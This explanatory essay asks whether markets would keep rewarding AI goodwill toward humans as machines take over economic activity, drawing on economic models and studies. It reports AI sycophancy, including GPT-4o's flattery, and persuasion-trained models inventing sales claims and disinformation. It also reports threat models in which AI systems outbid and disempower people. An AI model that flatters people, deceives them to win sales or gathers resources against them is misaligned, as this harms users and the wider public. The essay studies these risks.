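# Would markets keep rewarding goodwill toward humans in an economy dominated by machines?

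## What is a market demand for goodwill toward humans, and why might it disappear?

A market demand for goodwill toward humans is the willingness and ability to pay for systems and firms that treat humans well. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now sell to people, employ people, answer to human shareholders and work under laws that human voters can change, so they have commercial reasons to make products that treat people decently. Economists and AI researchers have started to ask what would happen to those reasons in a machine-dominated economy, where AI does most of the work and owns, or in practice directs, most of the wealth. No such economy exists, so the arguments rest mostly on formal models and historical analogies, along with a small but growing number of experiments on AI agents.

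A market gives weight to a preference in proportion to the money behind it. Suppose a thousand residents of a town would each pay 50 dollars to turn its one spare plot of land into a park, and a data-centre company offers 100,000 dollars for the plot. The company gets it, even if it would have been almost as happy with a field ten miles away. If each resident had another 100 dollars and put all of it toward the park, the residents would win, even though they wanted the park no more than before. Demand for kindness works the same way. If people want AI systems that are honest with the sick and patient with the old, somebody will try to sell them such systems as long as they can pay, but the same desire has no effect on the market if they can't.

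*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses a cup of coffee to illustrate how markets serve people today. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running. None of them has to care about the drinker, but the drinker needs money, which most people have because they can do work that somebody else will pay for.

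### Goodwill, good service and the appearance of care

Goodwill, strictly speaking, is a disposition to promote human welfare for its own sake. Good service is what a firm gives people because they pay. The appearance of care is a warm manner, which can accompany either or neither. An AI system that answered medical questions out of goodwill would keep helping a user whose subscription lapsed during an emergency. A system that offered only good service would give that user accurate answers until the subscription ran out. One with only the appearance of care would sound concerned, reassure people who ought to see a doctor, and keep its subscribers.

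For a customer with money, goodwill and good service are nearly the same, so people seldom need to tell them apart when they shop. The two differ once the customer runs out of money. Faked care is a problem even while the customer can still pay, because it can cost less than real care. A market can reward real care only to the extent that it is transparent, meaning that buyers can tell what an AI system will do, both before and after they buy it.

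People often confuse goodwill with alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match those of the humans it affects. A system can be more aligned with some humans than with others. A property-management system's goals might closely match the landlord's but barely match the tenants', and the landlord would have no commercial reason to complain.

### Why the demand exists now, and how it could fail

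People can use four roles to make firms serve them. As customers, they can buy elsewhere or organise a boycott. As workers, they can strike, quit, or stay out of an industry they think is harmful. As owners, they can replace the management or sell their shares. As voters, they can back laws that bind every firm, including those that don't care about pleasing anyone. These roles depend on one another, since most people use their wages to buy goods and any shares they own. Voters' influence also depends partly on economics. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states came to listen to their citizens largely because they needed their taxes, labour and military service.

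Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken all four roles without any machine seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, states and cultures now deliver roughly what humans want, partly because humans steer them deliberately by voting and buying, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. People overlook this dependence because nobody has seen an economy without it. If AI replaces human workers, their wages disappear, and so does the consumer spending those wages supported. A company that harms people can use competent machines when humans refuse the job, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for humans, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The losses also reinforce one another, because economic power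 brings political influence, which helps protect that economic power. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to keep themselves alive.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that AI differs from earlier machines. Past technology made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to know which sums are worth doing. AI could take over that judgement too. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, as they did after earlier waves of automation, people will keep earning wages and an early step in the argument will fail.

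Humans still decide nearly all spending in the United States, apart from the choices that firms have handed to software in areas such as trading and logistics. Consumer spending made up 67.7% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) in the second quarter of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic product*. The news agency AP gave a round figure of 70% in January 2026, in *Consumer spending pushes U.S. economy up 4.4% in third quarter*. Government spending, which humans also decide, accounted for another 17.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau. Business investment makes up most of the remainder, and human managers still direct most of it.

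The income behind that spending has shifted more. The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as compensation, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure of about 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Still, the record low casts some doubt on that description.

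The record low is also not good evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun. The labour share has been falling for decades because unions lost strength and well-paid manufacturing jobs moved abroad, as Daily Sabah reported in *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Automation is a more recent influence, and AI is only a possible one. The money that workers lost went to business owners and shareholders, who are also human, so a falling labour share shifts control of demand from some people to others well before it takes that control away from people altogether. Consumers still account for more than two thirds of GDP.

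### Three kinds of machine-dominated economy

The damage from lost wages would depend on who ended up with the money. In the mildest case, humans own and direct the machines. AI does the work, the profits go to shareholders, pension funds and perhaps, through taxes, everyone else, and people decide what to buy. Firms would still have strong reason to please human customers, but in proportion to their wealth. They would have as little reason to please a person with no shares and no claim on the state as they have to please a penniless person now.

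Humans might instead keep legal ownership of their wealth while machines decide how to spend it. This could happen without theft or a change in the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that let AI choose their investments and suppliers to outpace firms that make a human check each decision, so competition would push owners to delegate. Households could hand over their shopping for convenience. In both cases the spending decisions would be made by a machine buyer, an AI system that decides what to buy for a human, a firm or itself.

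In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call a system that shops for a person a proxy consumer and distinguish two ways it can fail. First, people can't specify all their preferences in advance, so the agent has to guess some of them and will sometimes guess wrong. If prices don't change, the owner simply gets a worse basket of goods, as if the owner had made the mistake. Second, agents' errors can distort prices, which normally reflect what people want. Prices stay accurate only if each buyer is too small to move the market and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Ten million shopping agents built on the same model could easily make correlated errors. If they all slightly favored one marketplace, prices would reflect that bias, and producers would respond to it as if it were what people wanted.

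This is theory, and in some of it buyers benefit. Hadfield and Koh also expect agents to make comparing offers much easier, which should help buyers. They cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the agents' skewed choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after accounting for the agents' mistakes.

The remaining possibility is that machines own wealth themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that in effect own themselves, and such a system could keep what it earns and spend it as it likes. This can be hard to distinguish from delegation, since a company whose human directors sign whatever its AI proposes still legally belongs to humans. But where machines do own the wealth, humans have no right to reclaim it. They have only what they can still earn or own, plus whatever machines choose to give them.

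### Keeping count

A line of bookkeeping helps to compare these cases. Write Y for total output. The human spending share, s, is the fraction of all spending that humans decide. The machine goodwill share, g, is the fraction of machine-directed spending that goes to human welfare without payment in return. Then:

**spending on human welfare = Y × [s + (1 − s) × g]**

The formula is an aid to thinking, not a theory, because it doesn't predict how Y, s or g will change. The condition "without payment in return" prevents double counting, because wages that machines pay to people are already counted in s when those people spend them.

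The formula also makes the human position look better than it is in two ways. It counts every dollar humans spend as supporting human welfare, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that human demand also sustains human trafficking. And it adds all human spending together, so a handful of trillionaires could account for all of s.

Where humans own and direct the machines, s is close to 1 and g hardly matters. Where humans own the machines but don't direct them, s is low and the demand for goodwill depends almost entirely on g, which then measures how faithfully the machines serve people. If proxy consumers never erred, g would be close to 1. Where machines own the wealth, s shrinks to whatever humans still earn or own, and g depends on what the machines value.

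Now suppose that output grows 100-fold while s and g each fall to 1%. Humans decide 1% of spending. Machines decide the other 99% and devote 1% of that to human welfare, which adds 0.99% of the total. The human share falls from nearly everything to 1.99%, but because the economy is 100 times larger, that share is about twice the entire original output.

Kulveit and colleagues call an outcome like this "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth in absolute terms but lose their influence over where the economy goes. They consider it an enormous loss even if living standards hold up, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. Someone who cares mainly about material comfort might accept this outcome.

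That comfort depends on the economy growing faster than the shares fall. With the same 100-fold growth but s and g at 0.1% each, an amount equal to about a fifth of the original output goes to human welfare. Share and amount have also moved in opposite directions in the past. The consumer share of US GDP rose from 74% in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but total consumer spending fell because the economy shrank so much during the Great Depression.

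How much the money buys depends on prices, above all those of land and energy. People need land and energy for food, housing and heat, and machines need them too. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outbid humans for both, making necessities unaffordable in an economy that looks rich, while entertainment and other products that take mostly cheap machine thought stay abundant. They call the extreme version of this outcome absolute disempowerment.

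In the worked case, the doubling disappears if the things people need become twice as expensive relative to output in general. If they become ten times as expensive, human purchasing power falls to about a fifth of its original level. The 100-fold growth may also be misleading, because when machines do most of the buying, Y mostly measures things that machines buy. It could rise 100-fold through growth in computing alone, with no increase in the supply of food.

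The formula takes Y as given, though it is unclear whether an economy can keep growing once hardly any of its customers are human. The size of s depends on whether humans stay rich enough to direct demand, and partly on their leverage, meaning what they can withhold from machines or the losses they can impose if the two sides reach no agreement. The size of g depends largely on where machine buyers' values come from, and on whether machines that spend on humans can keep their share of resources under competition. The closest human precedent is how much powerful people have spent on people with nothing to sell them. Taxes, ownership rules and other institutions could change both s and g.

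A high s doesn't guarantee that money buys goodwill. Humans could decide every dollar of spending and still pay for systems that only seem kind, if buyers can't tell which systems neglect people and prices don't reflect it. This could happen in today's AI market, without a machine-dominated economy.

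## Does today's market reward AI that is good to people, or AI that seems to be?

Humans still decide nearly all spending, so today's AI market gives some idea of how much goodwill human money buys under favorable conditions. Customers have wages, can choose among several rival assistants, and can complain in public. If the market rewards AI that only seems good to people even now, any later decline starts from a lower point than one might assume.

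The case that the market works is that developers lose business when their AI treats people badly. A person can cancel an assistant that keeps misleading them, and a firm can replace the supplier of a chatbot that embarrasses it in front of customers. The developer of a misbehaving model also risks bad press and lawsuits.

Customers can switch AI assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use them. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% deliberately used different ones for different tasks. Among users of Anthropic's assistant Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use, but people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to start using it.

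Claude would have a much larger share of the market if trust decided it. People who ranked both assistants on trust put Claude above OpenAI's ChatGPT by 59 to 41, but only 7% of users made Claude their main assistant, while 58% chose ChatGPT. People choose an assistant for many reasons besides trust, and switching gets harder once it has stored months of their conversations, preferences and files.

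### What people say they would pay

Zou also estimated how much people would pay for one part of decent treatment, the handling of private conversations. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could refuse both. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether humans would review the conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers would include sponsored content. Zou then fitted a model of how much each feature changes a plan's appeal, and converted each effect to dollars by dividing it by the appeal lost when the monthly price rises by a dollar. By this estimate, keeping human reviewers out was worth $11.20 a month, more than any other feature. People valued privacy more when the task was sensitive.

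Nobody actually paid the $11.20. In another survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people said how much they would pay for AI agents to help with various parts of life. The median was $8.99 a month for workplace support, $5 for medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. It would be odd if people valued keeping strangers out of their chats several times as much as the emotional support itself. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, but the gap is a good reason not to take either set of dollar figures literally.

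In the same survey, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something each month (odds ratio 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust had no significant bearing on the amount. Trust seems to attract customers without raising the price they will pay. The question was about AI in general, so a developer visibly more trustworthy than its rivals might still be able to charge a premium.

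People will pay more readily for a promise they can rely on. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalised service bid more than theory predicted. But the label removed all uncertainty, which neither a real company's promise nor an auditor's check of its systems can do.

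People often keep using chatbots that worry them. In F-Secure's survey *AI chatbots* (2026), 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots and still used them at least weekly. F-Secure sells security software, so it benefits from worried customers, and a survey of active users leaves out anyone who was worried enough to quit. Still, 35.5% of users rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident, which makes it hard for them to punish a company for wrong answers.

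These surveys mostly measure what people would pay for privacy, or for trust in general. They don't cover what anyone would pay for an assistant that tells them unwelcome truths or treats other people well at the customer's expense. Those behaviors are closer to goodwill, and customers may not want them at all.

### Training a model to win customers

A developer could skip the question of what customers value and train a model directly on whatever makes them buy. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates, and writing social media posts about news stories. (This is James Zou of Stanford, not the author of the survey above.)

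In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated shoppers with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the pitch that most shoppers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each shopper thought of the pitches. Simulated voters and social media users judged the messages in the other tasks. El and Zou then had GPT-4o compare each message with the original product description, biography or article and flag harmful content.

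The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the detailed results show that the vote gain came from Llama and the disinformation rise from Qwen. The abstract also gives relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is low. The table groups results by model, all from text-feedback training.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Type of harm | Rate before | Rate after |
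|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The harm usually went up, even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. They also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and across all measures harm rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell while its posts became more popular. The increases varied widely in size. Llama's sales training added about three misleading pitches per thousand, while Qwen's rate of social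 media disinformation nearly tripled.

It is less clear that the audience was rewarding the lies. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales barely changed, so dishonesty wasn't winning it many customers. Training on popular pitches may make a model more eager to add selling points, some of which it invents. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This shows that the persuasion carried over to humans, but it doesn't show which part of the description persuaded them.

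The simulated shoppers also never received the watch case, so they couldn't return it, leave an angry review or complain to a regulator. American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou think the silicone claim could count as one. Real markets would probably catch more lies like this than the simulation did. I expect much less correction in the news task, where one trained model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

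Few readers would discover the error, and the people harmed by false news often aren't the poster's customers. El and Zou note that the public usually bears such harm, and developers answer for it only if a court finds them liable.

### People like an assistant that agrees with them

Unlike misrepresentation, sycophancy (the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily) can do harm without giving customers a reason to complain, because they enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

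The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. Some got a model that approved of their behaviour, and others got one that disapproved. Those who got approval rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

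Approval also raised "moral trust" by 9%. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the six qualities behind that score, which include "has goodwill" and being truthful, considerate and genuine. So people credited the model with something close to goodwill because it took their side, even though it made them less likely to reconcile with someone they knew.

But Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering model with a harsh one, which they told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They didn't include a neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Most people would prefer a flatterer to a scold, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer a flatterer to a tactful friend. The study also recorded only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

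In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Before deciding, some participants chatted with an ordinary AI model, some chatted with a version that flattered them more, and some used no AI. The ordinary model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the way the user was leaning. For the more flattering version, the gap was 59 points.

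Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less keen to use it again, though this result was statistically weak (p < 0.10). Their answer about using it again carries some extra weight because it could affect which chatbot they got later. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' opening messages to 54 other models and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

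Both results can be true, because Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fair amount of flattery with a lot of it. People may want some validation but tire of more, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models could already be close to the level users like best. If so, the market does limit flattery, but to the level people enjoy most, which may not be the level that does them the most good.

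How much that matters depends on what people ask about. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary, mildly flattering model made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, apparently because its useful information outweighed its bias. But advice about an argument with a sister is harder to check, and the AI doesn't hear the sister's side.

### How users rate harmful conversations

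Experiments can only approximate how people use AI at home. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Several of them, including Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic or with people there, which gave them access to data outsiders rarely see. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the AI might leave a user with false beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution, and in others it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

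Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

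Users gave lower ratings when they could see what had gone wrong. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's words or judgements against their own values, and often said they regretted it. Ratings stayed above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message Claude wrote can see that the message did harm, while someone who now believes a conspiracy theory thinks Claude told them the truth.

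These ratings come from people who chose to leave one, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. A conversation might also have been rated highly for some other reason. It would still be risky to train a model on those ratings without correcting for this. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of such replies. That is better than following user ratings, but it gives users little protection.

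### GPT-4o and its users

When OpenAI relied too much on ratings, ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. The update was supposed to improve the model's personality, but it led to this indiscriminate praise. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

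OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it explained that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a later account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), it added that problems with a model's personality should be enough to block a launch.

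OpenAI's rollback of ChatGPT's sycophancy is probably the best evidence that the market can correct itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes pressure from users, AI experts and former executives. Some of OpenAI's own engineers acknowledged the problem, and journalists took an interest. The change took only a few days, and regulators could hardly have forced it that quickly. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI feared losing subscribers or was mostly embarrassed, and it may not have needed to decide which concern mattered more.

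But the same customers had helped cause the problem, since their ratings went into the training. They objected once the flattery became absurd, but a slightly subtler version might have kept getting thumbs up for months. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, users protested again, this time to keep it. Some may have missed its warmth, some its flattery, and some a familiar voice. Neither the customers nor a company that wants to please them can easily tell these reasons apart.

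Some lawmakers have concluded that customer pressure isn't enough. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) contains a recommendation to reintroduce chatbot legislation, on the grounds that AI companies haven't shown enough commitment to safety when it is voluntary. It calls for mandatory transparency, which would help customers as well as regulators. Good intentions wouldn't be enough either. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) points out that developers often can't explain why their systems respond as they do, and that responsibility inside a company is spread across many people.

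Today's market rewards goodwill as customers perceive it. This overlaps with real goodwill when people notice a harm quickly and know which product to blame, as they did with GPT-4o's most obvious flattery, but much less when the harm feels pleasant or falls on someone else. A machine-dominated economy should be compared with this flawed market, not with one in which everything people buy is good for them. Machine buyers might even improve on today's market if they checked products more thoroughly than people do and did so on people's behalf.

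## Can an economy run without human customers?

People often answer worries about a machine-dominated economy by asking who would buy the goods. Firms depend on sales, and most of their customers pay out of wages, so firms that put everyone out of work would destroy their own market. If this is right, humans have some protection that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, because firms would need to make sure people had money to spend.

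The dispute is at least a century old. The economist Tugan-Baranovsky, quoted by the Marxist writer Rosa Luxemburg, argued that workers' poverty need not stop growth, because capitalist production "creates its own market". In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), Bukharin scoffed at Tugan-Baranovsky's idea that a machine's consumption could replace a person's.

Much depends on what counts as demand. A family that buys bread is consuming. A bakery that buys flour, which it uses up, creates intermediate demand, and when it buys an oven that will last for years, it is investing. National accounts count the bread and the oven as final demand but leave out the flour, because the price of the bread already includes it. The bakery would have no use for flour or ovens if nobody ate bread. Some goods are useful for making one another, but the objection assumes that all business spending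 depends on consumers in the way the bakery's does.

### Three firms that sell only to one another

Suppose three fully automated firms make energy, chips and robots. Each firm needs the other two firms' products and uses them up within a year. It makes 110 units of its own product from 50 units of each input, and everything sells for a dollar a unit.

In the first year the firms together use up 100 units each of energy, chips and robots, and make 110 of each. The energy firm sells 55 units to the chip firm and 55 to the robot firm. It spends the 110 dollars it earns on 55 units of chips and 55 of robots, and the next year it makes 121 units of energy. The other firms do the same. Output grows by 10% a year, so after 49 years it is more than 100 times as large, though no person has bought anything.

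Human customers would slow this growth. If human owners took half of each year's surplus for their own use, the firms could reinvest only 105 units of each product, and growth would fall to 5%.

The growth comes entirely from the assumption that 100 units of inputs yield 110 of output. If they yielded only 95, the firms would shrink to nothing. Human customers couldn't prevent this, because they take products out without putting any in, but human workers might. To be self-contained, a machine economy must be able to run without human work, but it doesn't need human spending.

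The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), a translation of work he first presented at Princeton in 1932. He described each production process by the goods it uses up and the goods it makes, then looked for a state in which the whole economy grows by the same factor every period. In that state, the economy can't use more of a good than it has made, and no process earns more than the going rate of interest. Surplus goods are free, and processes that would lose money stand idle. He proved that such a state always exists, and that its growth rate equals its interest rate and depends only on the available technology. In the three-firm example both rates are 10%, since a firm can borrow $100 to buy inputs, sell its output for $110 and pay the interest out of the difference.

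In von Neumann's model, consumption is only an input to further production. He counted workers' food and clothing among the inputs of the process that employs them, and all other income goes back into production. If electricity and spare parts replaced the food and clothing, the equations would stay the same. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* adds owners who consume part of their profits. Growth then equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of profits they save, which is why it halved when the owners above took half the surplus.

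Von Neumann also assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit. An economy on one planet eventually runs out of land, so growth like that of the three firms can't go on forever.

### Korinek's artificially intelligent agents

In talks in 2018 and 2019, the economist Anton Korinek presented a framework centred on a fixed supply of land or energy. Economists usually treat humans as agents, who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects, which absorb investment and supply capital. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats them alike. Both absorb resources, supply something useful to production, and multiply at a rate that depends on how much they absorb. Korinek told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business that people eating and machines drawing electricity have the same basic economic function.

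He calls such machines artificially intelligent agents. They act by themselves in pursuit of goals, but they needn't be conscious. In a second talk, Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, noted that an entity can absorb resources without consciousness or a soul. His accounting rule is short:

**resources absorbed by humans + resources absorbed by machines = total output**

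Total output depends on human work, machine work and the fixed supply of land or energy. In this formula, human work can be zero.

In Korinek's simplest example, human and machine work are interchangeable, and each extra unit of work on the same land adds less output than the one before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose output is the square root of (land × work) and there are 100 units of land. Each machine does four units of work a year and needs two units of output to keep running and to build its eventual replacement. Twenty-five machines make 100 units and need only 50. If the other 50 go toward building more machines, their number grows. A hundred machines make 200 units and need all 200, so their number stops growing and the economy continues indefinitely without people.

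Korinek describes a state in which machines produce only for machines, and calls it the Malthusian maximum for machines, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow to the limit of their food supply. Korinek uses it to reject the "fallacy" that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

The same technology could support people instead, depending on who owns the land. Suppose humans own it and collect the rent. Each machine then has to cover its two units of upkeep from what it adds to output. A 26th machine would add less than that, so the number stays at 25. Those machines make 100 units and use 50, and the landowners live on the other 50.

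Korinek also concluded that if machine productivity keeps rising, human wages and numbers fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: machines have no property rights, so humans collect the rents; the scarce resources that go into human goods have no value to machines; or machines depend on some good that takes human labour to make.

The feasibility result is sound, but it follows almost directly from treating human and machine work as interchangeable. If power stations couldn't run without human engineers, removing the humans would reduce output to zero. Korinek has shown that an economy doesn't need human customers, which is a narrower claim than that machines could run one alone.

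Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, also tried to measure the machine economy using current statistics. He counted the consumption in US GDP as human absorption, investment as machine absorption and government spending as shared. Machine absorption came to 18% in the second quarter of 2018. He thinks that figure is much too low, because most of what machines absorb counts as intermediate spending. But investment also includes new houses, which people live in, and much of the rest pays for equipment that makes things for people, so the 18% is a poor measure of how much of the economy already runs for machines.

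### When the strong stop buying from the weak

A machine economy that doesn't need human customers might still be useful to humans, who could buy its cheap and excellent products. But *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which much more powerful agents end up adding nothing to the economic welfare of weaker ones.

In each round of the model, every agent spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on other agents' products. A buyer gets the same satisfaction from every dollar it spends with a given seller. Cai and colleagues look only at the very long run, after the money has settled into a stable pattern, and search for equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own spending.

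Two agents trade only if each gets at least twice as much value per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose a machine spends all its money on a woman's products. If she buys nothing back, she ends up with all the money and can spend it on her own products forever. If she buys everything from the machine, the money passes back and forth and she holds half of it on average, so the machine's products have to give her at least twice as much value per dollar to make up for that.

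Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs have no reason to buy from humans, since they could get more by spending the same money on themselves, and they would keep the money. So the money humans spend on the AIs never comes back, and a human who keeps buying from them eventually runs out. In every equilibrium, humans trade only with humans and AIs only with AIs.

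The model gives a clear reason why humans could lose machine customers, but its conclusion depends heavily on several assumptions. One is that prices never adjust. If a machine sells a chair for ten dollars, a human selling equally good chairs for 30 could cut the price to nine. The machines might then buy, especially if making chairs kept them from more valuable work. This is how poor countries trade with rich ones that are more productive at everything. But nine dollars might not cover the carpenter's food and rent, so humans could win back machine customers and still not earn a living.

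The model also has no owners or taxes. If machines paid 1% of their money to humans each round, as dividends, rent or tax, and humans spent 10% of theirs on machine products, humans would hold about 9% of all the money indefinitely and could keep buying.

The result also depends on looking at the very long run. A person who spends 1% of her remaining money on machines each year and never gets it back still has half of it after 69 years. If the machines sold her a cure for cancer in that time, they would have been useful to her. Cai and colleagues plan to add different types of products, a preference for earlier benefits and a growing money supply in future work. Until someone does, the result is better evidence about what happens when money flows only one way than about what superintelligent AI would be worth to people.

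Separation is also fairly harmless in this model. Humans keep trading with one another much as they would have without AIs, because the two groups don't compete for anything. But in Korinek's framework, the two groups compete for land and energy, and humans who lose access to these can't simply go back to their old economy.

### What the objection gets right

Firms that sell to people need customers with money, and layoffs could cause serious trouble in the transition to any machine economy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector in which each firm decides how many workers to replace with AI. Suppose a task costs 100 dollars in wages or 30 with AI. In the paper's illustration, a displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from other sources, and workers spend half of their income on the sector's products. With those proportions, automating the task reduces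 the sector's sales by 35 dollars. If the sector has ten equal firms, the one that automates saves 70 dollars and loses only 3.50 in sales, while its rivals lose the other 31.50 between them.

Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose together, about twice as much in a market with very many firms. If AI saved only 20 dollars on the task, the sector would lose 15 dollars each time a firm automated it, but that firm would gain 16.50 dollars. Owners and workers both end up worse off. Foreseeing this doesn't stop firms from automating, because automating is profitable whatever the other firms do.

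This counts against relying on firms' need for customers to protect people, because that need doesn't stop firms from destroying their own market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem.

But their model doesn't show that demand would collapse permanently. It first assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Without that assumption the problem shrinks, and with the 70-dollar saving it disappears if owners spend at least half of their profits there. The model also doesn't track the 30 dollars that the firm now pays for AI. Some of that money buys chips and electricity, so a chipmaker may gain business while a bakery loses it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the damage, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is plausible for sectors that serve people,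 but less so for those that supply machines. They also say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

A slump could still interrupt the shift to an economy without human customers. Investors build data centres partly because they expect to sell to people, or to firms that sell to people. If those sales collapsed early, investors might stop building before machines could sustain one another.

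Another good point in the objection is that while humans own the firms, profits must eventually serve some human purpose, even if the owners wait decades to spend them. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a speculative blog post, describes an imaginary company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other forever, but somebody has to pay for the first robot. The earliest companies sold to humans, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of orders should end with a person who wants something. Nobody wants an endless loop of steel and robots, so nobody would deliberately finance one.

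That purpose may have little to do with people in general. An owner who wants to settle other planets will buy rockets, and the rocket factory doesn't need customers among the unemployed. Slate Star Codex also suggests that each company in a long chain could slightly misjudge what the next one wants, until the last serves nobody. A loop could even grow because buyers can't tell that a machine is producing only more machines.

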